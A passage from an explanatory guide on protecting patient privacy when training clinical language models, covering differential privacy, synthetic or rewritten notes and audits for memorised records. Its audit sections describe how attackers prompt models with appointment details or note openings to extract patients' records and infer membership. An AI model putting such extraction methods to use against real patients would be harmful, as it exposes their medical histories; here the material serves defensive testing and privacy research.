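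6. Test rare conditions separately. List the ones in which a missed case would do serious harm, and report recall for each along with the number of test patients. If the model finds 16 of 20 patients with a disease, its true recall could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The hospital may need to add cases from other years to get a usable answer. If it still has too few, it should treat the model as untested for that disease.

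7. Compare patient groups. Report recall and false alarms by age, sex, ethnicity and language, and for combinations such as older women. Then compare each gap with the same gap in the non-private model. Suppose recall is 84% for men and 82% for women without DP, and 76% and 68% with it. The gap has grown from two points to eight, and an overall figure of 72% would hide that.

8. Apply the threshold to every group and condition that matters. If the private model fails, the hospital can collect notes from more patients, or accept a larger ε and restrict who can use the model. It should also look at how the starting model did. In the tests by Jawad and colleagues, Qwen was more accurate before any fine-tuning on clinical notes, with or without DP. A hospital that gets the same result on its own task has no reason to train on its patients' records at all.

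## Training on synthetic or rewritten notes instead of real ones

A hospital can build privacy protection into the text, rather than into the training of the final model, by giving the developer artificial or altered notes. The developer can then label the notes, share them and train any number of models on them by ordinary methods. This works only if the notes keep enough medical content to learn from and the process that made them protects patients, and synthetic notes don't necessarily meet either condition.

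### Three places to add the noise

A hospital can train a generator on its real notes with DP-SGD, which limits how much each note can influence the generator, and then use the generator to write new notes. Generating notes uses no more of the privacy budget after training, so the hospital can produce any number of them without increasing ε.

Generation-time privacy requires no training. An ordinary language model reads a small group of real notes and writes a new one like them, while software limits how much any one real note can affect the choice of each word. Each word uses some of the privacy budget, so writing a longer note, or a second note based on the same real ones, uses more of it.

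A third method rewrites each real note by randomly replacing its words with others of similar meaning. The guarantee covers the wording, so a reader can't be sure whether the original said "sertraline" or the name of a similar drug. This method needs far more noise because each rewritten note comes from a single patient's note instead of many patients' notes combined. Again, every word uses some of the privacy budget, as does every new version of the same note.

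As with a finished private model, later uses of the notes cost no further privacy. The proof of this post-processing property is short. Let *M* be the process that made the notes, and let *D* and *D′* be the hospital's records with and without Ruth Calloway's note. Suppose a developer applies a procedure *f* to the synthetic notes, such as training a classifier. For any set *T* of possible classifiers, let *S* be all the collections of notes from which *f* would produce a classifier in *T*. Then

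$$\Pr[f(M(D)) \in T] = \Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[f(M(D')) \in T] + \delta$$

The classifier therefore has the same (ε, δ) guarantee as the notes. If training involves randomness, the inequality holds for each fixed set of random choices, so it also holds when averaged over them.

The argument fails if anyone uses the real notes again. This happens easily because a generator usually needs a prompt describing what to write about, and researchers often build prompts from real notes. If a prompt contains "retired cello teacher" from Ruth's record, the synthetic note can mention a cello teacher no matter how much noise the hospital added during training.

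### What private generators have achieved

Published results on private generators seem to conflict. *Differential Privacy on Large Language Models for Privacy Preserving Clinical Coding* (Marshall, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports work at the University of Western Australia in which classifiers trained on notes from private generators matched or beat those trained on notes from non-private generators. Classifiers trained on Dufour and Duncan's private synthetic notes did far worse than those trained on real notes, staying near 0.22 micro-F1 at every ε.

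The two studies used different baselines. Marshall and colleagues compared two kinds of synthetic notes, so their comparison misses any accuracy that both kinds lose. Dufour and Duncan compared synthetic notes with real ones but did not test a non-private generator, so the gap they found includes any loss from generation itself as well as from noise. They attribute the gap to the quality of the synthetic text, which lacked the variety of real summaries. Scores stayed flat when ε tripled from 2 to 6, which fits that explanation, since reducing the noise should have helped if noise were the main problem.

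A generator can do much better when it is given more information. In *De-identification is not enough*, GPT-3.5 wrote notes from key phrases taken from each real note, without DP. A classifier trained on those notes to assign the 50 most common codes scored 0.66 to 0.68, compared with 0.69 for one trained on the real notes.

The task also affects how large the loss looks. In *Controllable Synthetic Clinical Note Generation with Privacy Guarantees*, Baumel, Manoel and colleagues (2024) trained a small Microsoft model, Phi-2, to write notes in the style of MIMIC. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on those notes, then fine-tuned it on separate labelled texts to find mentions of drugs, diseases and social circumstances. The table gives RoBERTa's average F1 across four tests.

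| Notes used for continued pretraining | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2 | 0.845 |
| Synthetic, ε = 4 | 0.847 |
| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 0.845 |
| Synthetic, no DP | 0.851 |
| Real MIMIC notes | 0.852 |

Privacy appears to lower the score by less than 0.01, but the real notes improved it by only 0.009. The private notes provided between a fifth and a half of that improvement, and the non-private ones provided nearly all of it. Differences this small could also be due to chance. A task that a model can do almost as well without clinical notes can't be used to judge whether synthetic notes are a good substitute for real ones.

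Baumel and colleagues also built their prompts from medical details in MIMIC documents, which the generator's guarantee doesn't cover.

### Identifiers that reappear

DP training doesn't remove names from the notes, so a generator trained this way can still write them. In *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, a study from Manitoba, Laval and McGill universities, Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens. They fine-tuned three models on 1,304 notes containing realistic false identifiers. They then took key phrases from every note, removed the identifiers, prompted each model with the phrases, and checked whether the synthetic version contained identifiers from the matching original. The table gives the average number of notes whose identifiers reappeared when the researchers extracted up to 100 phrases with each of two programs.

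| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 |

Even at ε = 1, Llama 3.1 reproduced identifiers from about 2% of the notes, almost the same share as without DP. This doesn't violate the DP guarantee, which limits how much a whole note can influence the model but doesn't prevent the model from producing any particular word. In one case, the original note listed a patient's employer as "Alaska Air". The prompt's only reference to the employer was that he "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines", which it could have produced without being trained on his note.

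Sarkar and colleagues suspect that much of the leakage comes from names the models had learned before fine-tuning. They could have tested this by running the same prompts through the original models. But a correctly guessed name can harm the patient as much as a memorised one if it appears beside an accurate medical history.

GPT-2 leaked less with DP, but it also wrote less about each patient. Its notes included 24% of the requested phrases without DP and only 5 to 6% with it. The researchers measured quality by such overlaps in wording and meaning and didn't test the notes on a clinical task, so their results don't show how useful any of the notes would be.

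Prompts had a much larger effect than ε. When the researchers left identifiers in the prompts, the number of affected notes rose to between 257 and 323 for the two Llama models. A hospital should therefore remove identifiers from both the prompts and the notes used to train the generator, then run a detector over the output.

### Generating notes from medical terms

Even without names, the medical details in a prompt can be distinctive. Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, found that more than half of the MIMIC-IV notes they examined contained a medical term that appeared in no other note. In some sections, such as medication, over 96% of notes had a unique combination of terms.

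Their system, Term2Note, protects the terms as well as the generator. It works as follows.

1. Software divides a real note into up to six sections and extracts the medical terms from each. Ruth's might include "heart failure", "depression" and "furosemide".
2. It converts each list of terms into numbers, adds noise, and has a model turn the result into a new list. The new list is similar in meaning but usually not identical.
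3. A generator trained with DP-SGD on other notes writes each section from the new terms and the sections before it.
4. The system writes several versions of the note, and another model picks the most fluent. This step doesn't use the real notes, so it costs no privacy.

The researchers trained the generator on about 122,000 notes and made synthetic versions of 204 others. They then trained classifiers to assign 20 broad groups of diagnosis codes and tested them on real notes. In the table, ε applies to both the terms and the generator. Macro-AUROC is the average AUROC over the code groups.

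| Notes used to train the classifier | Micro-F1 | Macro-AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.570 | 0.589 |
| Synthetic, no DP | 0.492 | 0.515 |
| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 0.523 | 0.502 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5 | 0.548 | 0.503 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2 | 0.519 | 0.513 |

Wu and colleagues describe this performance as comparable to that of real notes. The micro-F1 scores support this description and are more than twice Dufour and Duncan's, although broad groups are much easier to assign than 50 specific codes. But the macro-AUROC was about 0.5, which means that, averaged over the groups, the classifiers did no better than guessing at identifying which patients had a given kind of diagnosis. Assigning the most common codes to almost every patient can inflate micro-F1, as it would in Dufour and Duncan's test.

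Even classifiers trained on real notes reached a macro-AUROC of only 0.589, probably because each learned from about 163 notes. The test was too small to show whether Term2Note's output can replace real notes. It also can't rank the privacy budgets, since the version without DP had the lowest micro-F1.

There is better evidence that the notes look realistic. MAUVE is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a collection of generated text resembles a real one. In a test at ε = 8 with unprotected prompts, notes written section by section scored 0.53, while notes written all at once scored 0.02.

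Two physicians each looked for clinical problems in 20 of the notes, and one physician found no problems in 45% of those notes. The problems they found included conflicting medications and omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, being described as an antibiotic. A model trained on such notes could learn the same mistakes.

Term2Note's privacy guarantee applies to each note individually. The total ε is the larger of the two budgets instead of their sum, because the terms and the generator's training data come from different notes. If a patient has notes in both groups, the budgets add up for that patient.

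### Adding privacy as the model writes

A language model writes text by scoring every possible next token and then picking one at random, favouring high scores. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) adds privacy at this step. For each token, it runs the model once on each of *B* real notes and once with no real note. It subtracts the score without a note from each of the others to isolate each note's contribution. It then limits each contribution to between −*C* and *C*, averages them, and adds the average back to the score without a note.

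Suppose the synthetic note so far ends with "History of". The model scores "depression" at 2 without a real note and at 5 with Ruth's, so her note contributes 3. With *C* = 0.5, the software reduces this to 0.5, and averaging over seven notes reduces it to about 0.07. So her note can raise the odds of "depression", relative to a word it doesn't affect, by only about 7%.

These small influences accumulate over the text. For a synthetic note of up to *T* tokens, the total cost is

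$$\rho = \frac{T C^2}{2 B^2 \tau^2}$$

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice of tokens is, and ρ is a measure of privacy loss that converts to ε. For 500 tokens with *C* = 0.5, *B* = 7 and τ = 1, ρ is about 1.28, which gives an ε of about 9.7 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Using 14 real notes lowers ε to about 4.5 but requires 15 runs of the model per token instead of 8. Doubling the length to 1,000 tokens raises ε to about 14.

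If each real note goes into only one group, making more synthetic notes from other groups doesn't raise ε for any single note, but a patient whose notes fall into several groups has a weaker guarantee.

On MIMIC discharge summaries, InvisibleInk produced text of similar quality to an earlier method's with about an eighth of the computation. The earlier method limited the model's entire score for each token, which mostly reflects ordinary English, so it needed far more real notes per token. InvisibleInk is still slow, and the hospital needs access to the model's token scores, which rules out many hosted models.

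The patients' notes contributed little to the result. At ε = 10, the synthetic notes had a MAUVE of 0.72 with groups of seven and 0.75 with groups of 31. The same small model scored 0.69 without reading any patient notes at all. At ε = 1, groups of seven scored 0.67, which is slightly worse than not using the notes. (These scores aren't comparable with Term2Note's, since the studies set up the measure differently.)

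Vinod and colleagues did not test their synthetic medical notes on a clinical task. Their only test of a classifier trained on synthetic text used Yelp reviews. Before using any privacy budget, a hospital should check whether a public model can write good enough notes for its purpose without access to patient records.

### Rewriting real notes with noise

In word-by-word rewriting, software represents each word as a point in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. It moves the point by a random amount and substitutes a word near the new position. "History of depression, takes sertraline" might become "History of anxiety, takes ibuprofen". A common version, metric DP, guarantees for any two words *x* and *x′* and any replacement *z* that

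$$\Pr[M(x) = z] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x, x')}\, \Pr[M(x') = z]$$

where *d* is the distance between the two words. The guarantee weakens as the distance grows, so an ε of 8 here doesn't mean the same as an ε of 8 for DP-SGD. The privacy loss also adds up over every word in the note.

The method is poorly suited to clinical notes. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) points out that the method treats every word as sensitive, so it changes drug names as readily as surnames. It may also leave Ruth's story recognisable, because a replacement such as "boat crash" is close in meaning to "ferry accident". *DP-IPI* (2026) proposes a rewriting method aimed at indirect identifiers such as the accident.

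Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tested metric DP and a similar method, RANTEXT, on 102 intensive-care notes, with ε from 8 to 1,024. They also masked identifiers with placeholders, both alone and before the DP step. They trained models on each version to tell drugs from disorders and to judge whether a drug had caused a disorder or was treating it. The table shows each approach's best F1 at any ε.

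| Version of the notes | Drug or disorder | Cause or treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Masked by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Masked by a small tagger | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| DP rewriting alone | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Tagger, then DP rewriting | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Language model, then DP rewriting | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The best scores with DP all came at ε = 512 or more, where the formal guarantee is practically meaningless. At ε = 8, no version with DP scored above 0.19 on the first task, and too few labelled drug–disorder pairs remained to train a model for the second.

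Rewriting did not reliably hide identifiers either. At high ε, many words, including names, stay unchanged. At the highest values of ε, RANTEXT alone left over 70% of identifiers exposed. Only masking with a language model before the DP step kept exposure below 10%.

Miranda and colleagues therefore recommend masking first and then adding DP. They also report that masking first improves accuracy, but their scores for the first task are too erratic to show this. The same score, 0.1854, appears in 16 of the 48 combinations of method and ε, which suggests that many of the models gave the same answer to every input.

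Differential privacy caught identifiers that masking had missed, but it cut accuracy by about half. Masking had missed many because the detectors were weak. Under strict scoring, which counted a partly visible identifier as a miss, GPT-4o missed 310 of 879 identifiers and DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model missed 380. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed a far smaller share in the Texas notes. A hospital would probably protect patients better, and preserve more of the medical information, by improving its detector than by adding noise to every word.

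A language model can paraphrase a note fluently, but *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) notes that ordinary paraphrasing carries no formal differential privacy guarantee. *Demo*, a workshop paper on sanitising medical documents, warns that membership inference can still reveal which private words the original contained.

### Synthetic notes without differential privacy

*De-identification is not enough* illustrates the privacy risk of generating synthetic notes without DP, using accurate notes written by GPT-3.5. The researchers attacked classifiers trained on real or synthetic notes to identify the patients whose real notes were used, either directly or to generate the synthetic notes. They measured the attacker's advantage as the share of these patients correctly identified as members minus the share of outsiders wrongly identified as members.

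| Notes used to train the classifier | Micro-F1 for coding | Attacker's advantage | Attack AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, without DP | 0.66–0.68 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.71–0.74 |

The synthetic notes were nearly as useful and nearly as risky as the real ones. This is unsurprising because each prompt listed phrases from one real note in their original order. A note written from Ruth's phrases could describe her whole illness in new sentences. When each extraction program could pick at most 250 phrases instead of 1,000, the attacker's advantage fell by only 0.03 with one version of GPT-3.5 and 0.01 with another.

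The attack assumed that the attacker had the patient's original note and could see the classifier's probability for every code. It also used the classifier's own training records to learn how to recognize members. Most real attackers would do worse. But the comparison between real and synthetic notes is fair because it used the same attack on both, and it gives no reason to treat synthetic notes as safe.

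### What a buyer should ask for

A company or hospital that acquires synthetic notes usually can't see the originals, so it depends on the seller for most of the evidence. It should ask for the following.

- A list of every step that used real notes. This includes training, prompts, medical terms, diagnosis labels and any selection of the best output by comparison with real notes. The stated ε should cover all of these steps and apply to a whole patient.
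- The number of releases. A seller with a DP-trained generator can supply more notes at no privacy cost if the prompts don't use patient data. With generation-time privacy or rewriting, a second batch from the same real notes adds to the total, even if it goes to another customer.
- A search for real identifiers in the output. The seller should also search for identifiers of patients whose notes it did not use, to estimate how many matches are coincidences. Long passages copied from real notes need a separate search.
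- An attack that uses only the synthetic text. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) shows that an attacker can infer membership without access to the generator. One method, described in *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), looks at how often short sequences of words appear.
- Details of any canary test. Canaries are invented records that testers plant in the training data to see whether they come out again. In Wu and colleagues' test, three of five reappeared without DP and none did at ε = 8. But a generator can memorise a strange canary and still rarely write it, so finding none is weak evidence. A better canary begins like an ordinary note and ends with something unusual. Even a good audit shows only the minimum risk.
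- Accuracy on real notes, for the buyer's own task. The seller should compare models trained on the private synthetic notes, on non-private synthetic notes, on real notes, and on notes that a public model wrote without patient data. Scores for each diagnosis would expose a classifier that gives everyone the common codes.
- A review by clinicians who look for errors. They should check whether each note agrees with its labels and with itself, and whether the drugs fit the diagnoses. They should read extra notes about rare conditions, where the generator had the fewest examples to learn from.

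## Testing the trained model for leaked patient information

A model trained on cleaned or synthetic notes can still reproduce parts of a patient's record, so a hospital has to attack the finished model to check for leaks. European regulators expect the same of developers who claim that a model is anonymous. Testers decide what an attacker might know about a patient, prompt the model with those facts and compare the output with the patient's record. They repeat the attack on patients outside the training data and disregard copied text that would be the same for almost anyone.

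### Deciding what the attacker knows

Ronaghi and colleagues audited their nine-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way after training it for three epochs (complete passes through the data) on 378,035 identifiable family-medicine notes. The notes came from 26,948 patients who each had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, so the results are closer to a worst case than to an estimate for a typical hospital model.

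The researchers imagined attackers with different amounts of information. For Ruth Calloway, the least informed attacker would know only what an acquaintance knows: her age and sex, that she is a widow, that she taught the cello, and how many children she has. Other attackers would also have her name, or her name and part of her medication list, which a pharmacist or carer might see. The researchers removed any drug that would reveal the diagnosis they were testing for, so they would remove sertraline from the list when testing for depression. Another attacker would have an appointment reminder showing her name, birth date, latest visit date, doctor and practice. The best-informed attackers would have the opening of the note itself.

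A hospital should choose simulated attacks that suit its own records. If it replaced names with surrogates before training, the name "Ruth Calloway" should not appear in the training data. The testers should then also prompt the model with details that de-identification left in the records, such as the cello and the ferry accident.

### Prompting the model

Early attempts to extract patients' details had little success. In 2021 Lehman and colleagues tried to recover names and the associated conditions from a BERT model pretrained on MIMIC-III notes. Ronaghi and colleagues report that their fill-in-the-blank prompts and other simple probes recovered nothing meaningful. The result is now mainly of historical interest because BERT is designed to predict missing words, not write text. *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* explains that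 testers can give a text-writing model the start of a record and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. They can't do that with a BERT model fine-tuned to output labels.

When the prompt contained the details from an appointment reminder, 95.9% of the newer model's outputs included at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's own notes. Those outputs drew on 2.8 different notes on average, so a reminder about one visit exposed text from other visits. Copied text made up 4.8% of the average output when the attacker knew only what an acquaintance would, and 85.6% when the attacker had the patient's complaint and its history.

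Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that a model reproduces more of its training text when the prompt is longer. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale, one per patient. They then gave it the opening of a record and checked whether its continuation matched at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original.

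| Length of prompt | Copied text before fine-tuning | Copied text after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

The model matched some records even before fine-tuning, presumably by using stock phrases or repeating parts of the prompt. With the longest prompts, an audit that did not account for those matches would overstate the effect of training on the records by about a third.

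Li and colleagues found that 3,192 identifiers in the fine-tuned model's 10,000 outputs matched the patient's record, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. The count alone doesn't show how much the model memorised, because the model can produce a matching age by repeating it from the prompt or guessing it.

In a separate test on clinical guidelines, varying how randomly the model chose its words changed the copying rate by only about 1.2 percentage points, so testers may not need to try many settings. Most of the copied text appeared in the first 100 tokens of the output, so testers may be able to find most of it with short outputs.

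### Comparing patients inside and outside the training data

To measure how often the model revealed a diagnosis, whether or not it copied text, Ronaghi and colleagues chose 400 patients for each of the six diagnoses. Half were in the training data and half were not, and about half of each group had the diagnosis. The researchers matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. They then used GPT-5 to check whether each output attributed the diagnosis to the patient.

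The table gives the average AUROC over the six diagnoses for patients in the training data, and how much higher it was than the average for matched patients outside that data.

| What the attacker knows | AUROC, patients in training data | Difference from patients outside |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medication | 0.59 | 0.02 |
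| Name, birth date, latest visit, clinician, practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Without the appointment details, the model did almost as well on patients outside its training data as on those in it, so most of its small success came from general medical patterns. With those details, the AUROC for patients in the training data was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, but only 0.58 for depression. The abortion and HIV scores were 0.29 and 0.32 higher than for patients outside the training data. The HIV comparison is less reliable because the proportions of men and women differed noticeably between the two groups of HIV patients.

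These scores leave out outputs that didn't mention the diagnosis. With the appointment details, only 76 of 200 outputs counted for abortion and 62 of 200 for HIV. The model correctly attributed an abortion to about 58 of the 101 patients who had had one, and HIV to about 31 of the 91 who had it. It made about one false attribution across both tests. These estimates are calculated from the published figures. An attacker would miss most of the HIV patients but could trust nearly every positive answer about this test group.

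That confidence may not extend to the whole training set, where only 0.9% of patients had HIV. Among 1,000 typical patients from that set, the model would correctly identify about three of the nine with HIV. If it also misidentified 1% of the others as having HIV, it would produce about ten false positives. The test included only about 109 patients without HIV, so even zero errors among them wouldn't rule out a 1% error rate.

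The judge's verdicts also need checking. A human reviewer who read 300 outputs disagreed with 19 of GPT-5's 51 positive verdicts, mostly where the only evidence was a symptom. The researchers then reviewed by hand all 1,084 positive verdicts based only on a symptom, and reversed 890 that would otherwise have counted as disclosures in the scores above.

### Separating boilerplate from personal facts

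Much of the copied text in this experiment was template text, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient didn't have, which gave the attacker no information about the patient. With the appointment details in the prompt, template text made up 36% of the copied tokens. The share was about 87.5% in the part of the note that goes through each body system in turn.

To sort copied text, testers can first write rules that recognise the hospital's headings and stock phrases. Ronaghi and colleagues checked their own rules on 200 passages. The rules had correctly labelled all 100 passages marked as template text and 94 of the 100 marked as revealing. Testers can then search the whole training collection for each copied passage to count the patients whose notes contain it. In this study, 45% of copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% appeared in the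 notes of more than 8,000 patients.

A passage that appears in many patients' records can still be harmful. "History of depression" probably appears in thousands of notes, but if the model writes it after Ruth's name and birth date, the attacker learns something about her. Testers can use the search to check whether a passage could have come from someone else's record, but they still have to judge what it discloses.

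Counting only exact copies can also understate memorisation. Li and colleagues found up to twice as many possible cases when they included close matches and passages with the same meaning.

### Planting random labels

Even a good comparison group leaves some doubt about whether a model has memorised a record or inferred its contents from the prompt. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt by randomly assigning each patient the label A or B and adding it to the end of the patient's record before training. Nothing in a patient's medical history could predict the label, so a model that recovers the labels more often than chance must have memorised something about individual patients.

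Their model was much smaller than Qwen, with 49.5 million parameters. It learned from the coded hospital records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. These records list events such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, but contain no clinical notes. Early in training, the model recovered the labels with an AUROC of 0.512. At its best checkpoint (the saved version that predicted new records most accurately), the AUROC was 0.549, compared with 0.500 for patients outside the training data.

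The model did memorise some of its training data, but too weakly to expose individuals. At the best checkpoint, it gave the correct label a probability above 75% for only one of 228,508 patients, and it gave the wrong label a probability that high for one other.

A low score could also mean that the test was too weak to detect memorisation. To check this, the researchers overfitted a model to 1,000 patients. The AUROC rose to 1.0 for those patients and stayed at 0.5 for everyone else, so the test can detect strong memorisation.

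Stibbe and colleagues also tried to extract real diagnoses from a matching model trained without the labels. They chose patients with depression and gave the model just enough of each record to distinguish it from all the others, leaving out the depression code. At the best checkpoint, the model produced that code in 16.4% of its continuations for training patients and 16.8% for patients outside the training data, a difference that could easily be chance. The test could have missed some leaks, because about a third of the patients' first depression codes came more than 1,000 tokens into the record, possibly too late for the model's continuation to reach them.

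The hospital must plant labels before training, so if the finished model has none, the hospital has to train a second one. The labelled model by Stibbe and colleagues predicted outcomes such as death in hospital about as well as the ordinary one, so planting labels at the start may reduce accuracy only slightly. One random letter per patient isn't sensitive, so a hospital could leave the labels in the model it releases.

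### Why the two audits disagree

The two audits gave very different results, and the models differed in several ways that could explain it.

| | Ronaghi and colleagues | Stibbe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Clinical notes | Coded events |
| Names and visit dates | Present | Absent |
| Copying between notes | Common | No notes to copy |
| Parameters | 9 billion | 49.5 million |
| Parameters per training token | About 9 | About 0.17 |

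Names and dates probably matter a great deal to an attacker. An appointment reminder gives the attacker the name and date that open a patient's note. A coded record has no such opening, so the attacker must supply a sequence of medical events, which may be similar to those of other patients.

Copying between notes may have contributed too. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. But repetition within a patient's file isn't essential, because Li and colleagues' model copied text even though they used only one record per patient.

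The larger model also had about 50 times as many parameters for each token of training data, which gave it more capacity to memorise. The number of training passes could also explain the difference. If every batch was full, the settings that Stibbe and colleagues report imply about 500 passes through the data by the best checkpoint, compared with three for Qwen. Neither study varied these factors separately, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

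### Telling recall from medical reasoning

A hospital that trained on all its patients may have no good comparison group. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) suggests changing a personal detail in the prompt instead. If the model predicts alcohol abuse for a patient aged 48 but not for an otherwise identical patient aged 47 or 49, it may be recalling one person's record. If the prediction hardly changes, the model is more likely using a general pattern.

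Tonekaboni and colleagues used this test on EHRMamba2, a model trained on coded MIMIC-IV records. After reading a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, the model predicted HIV in over 30% of its continuations, which is a reasonable medical inference. It also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old with a history of falls, although nothing else in the prompt pointed to alcohol. The researchers flag predictions like the alcohol one for the age test. In the two examples they show in detail, one of alcohol abuse and one of hepatitis C, predictions were similar for patients of nearby ages, which suggests the model learned a general pattern.

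A stable prediction doesn't rule out memorisation, though. If testers changed Ruth's age by a year, the ferry accident would still identify her. They should therefore change the most distinctive details as well as the demographic ones, and use patients outside the training data whenever they can.

The same researchers also looked for sensitive information in embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a patient. A hospital should run this test if it plans to share embeddings with other developers. Classifiers trained on EHRMamba2's embeddings predicted sensitive diagnoses no better than chance, even when the researchers gave them part of the original training data.

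### Testing for membership

Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, ran a membership inference attack on Llemr, a model that answers questions about coded MIMIC-IV records. They took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from outside it, then measured how well Llemr predicted each answer. It did slightly better on the training pairs, giving the attack an AUROC of 0.54.

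At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of question-answer pairs from outside the training data, the attack correctly flagged 1.46% of training pairs. With 10,000 pairs of each kind, that would be 146 correct flags and 100 false ones. Rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference (1.59%), so an attacker wouldn't need the exact training text.

This result is reassuring, but the attack was weak. Nemecek and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and did not train shadow models. They also tested each pair separately. If Llemr's training data contain many questions about one patient, an attacker might be able to combine small signals from all of them into stronger evidence.

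### What a passed audit shows

Passing an audit means that particular attacks failed on the patients tested. If none of 300 tested patients is exposed, the true exposure rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 270 people in a training set the size of Ronaghi and colleagues'. Testers should also investigate the highest-scoring patients individually, because an average can hide a few who are badly exposed.

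Tonekaboni and colleagues run separate tests on patients over 85 and on those with a diagnosis or procedure that appears only once in the training data. They point out that these patients are easier to identify, which makes any leak about them more serious.

Stronger attacks may later succeed where current ones fail. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* cites work from 2022 showing that the standard shadow-model attack substantially understates leakage. It also suggests a cheap way to repeat audits. AI agents given written instructions but no code carried out four kinds of attack on small clinical prediction models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs, at total costs of $12 and $8 respectively. Auditing a large language model would take more computing power, but a hospital could have an agent rerun its tests whenever a better attack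 appears.

The hospital should also test the exact version it plans to release. Ronaghi and colleagues tested a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They warn that such training might suppress copying but also make a model more likely to answer questions about patients.

An audit gives a lower bound on how much a model leaks, which can be checked against the upper bound guaranteed by differential privacy. With DP-SGD at ε = 2, for example, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members as part of the training data can correctly identify at most about 3.4% of members. If auditors identify 6% at the same false positive rate in a large enough test, the developer has made a mistake in the code or the privacy accounting.

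An audit can also test for leaks that a note-level guarantee doesn't cover, such as those that come from a patient's many notes combined or from information already in the public model before it was trained on patient records. Auditors can attack the model using everything the hospital holds on one patient and see what the model's output reveals, whatever the source. For models with a large ε, audit results may be the main evidence of safety.

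### Reducing memorisation without differential privacy

If a model fails testing, the hospital can try several remedies before adding noise to training. None guarantees privacy, and the evidence for most is indirect.

Removing repeated text is an obvious first step, but it needs to cover slightly altered copies as well as exact ones. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found that an altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one, and that standard duplicate removal leaves altered copies in place. If Ruth's 14 notes each describe her depression in slightly different words, and the effects add up, the model could memorise the description as well as if it had read about 11 identical copies. They also found that shared wording matters more than shared meaning, so software that looks for overlapping phrases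 should find most of the harmful repeats. They studied general language models, so the effect on a clinical model still needs testing.

Training for fewer epochs may both reduce memorisation and improve the model. Ronaghi and colleagues trained Qwen for three epochs. It predicted new notes best after the first epoch and got worse over the next two, while its predictions on the training notes kept improving. They report leakage only for the final version, so their results don't show whether stopping after the first epoch would have reduced it.

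Li and colleagues found a related pattern in PMC-LLaMA, a medical model fine-tuned on exam questions. The public version copied text in 18.2% of tests, compared with 3.0% for a version they retrained. They suspect the original developers trained the public version for too long. But stopping early doesn't fully prevent copying, since they did this for their models trained on Yale patient records and those models still copied text.

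A smaller model, or one with fewer trainable parameters, usually memorises less. In the tests on clinical guidelines, a model with 70 billion parameters copied text 21.8% of the time, while a version with 7 billion did so 10.5% of the time. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA on reports of drug side effects. Memorisation rose with the LoRA rank, which sets how many parameters are added, but levelled off at higher ranks. Memorisation also depended on which parts of the model the added parameters adjusted. Lowering the rank may therefore help, but the hospital should check that the model still learns the clinical task.

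Removing identifiers before training should make the appointment-reminder attack much harder, because thorough cleaning would remove or replace everything on the reminder. Ronaghi and colleagues leave testing this to future work. Cleaning also misses some details. When Li and colleagues read 200 of their model's outputs by hand, they found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed, 23 of them the patient's sex. They also found 98 other sensitive details outside the standard categories, such as histories of substance use.

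A hospital can also restrict the model's output to what staff need, such as a readmission score or a diagnosis code. This prevents the model from reproducing notes but doesn't prevent membership attacks.

Further training on other data does not reliably remove memorised text. Li and colleagues tested Meditron, a medical model that had memorised parts of clinical guidelines, before and after fine-tuning it on exam questions. With the longest prompts, both versions reproduced 87% of the passages that at least one of them reproduced.
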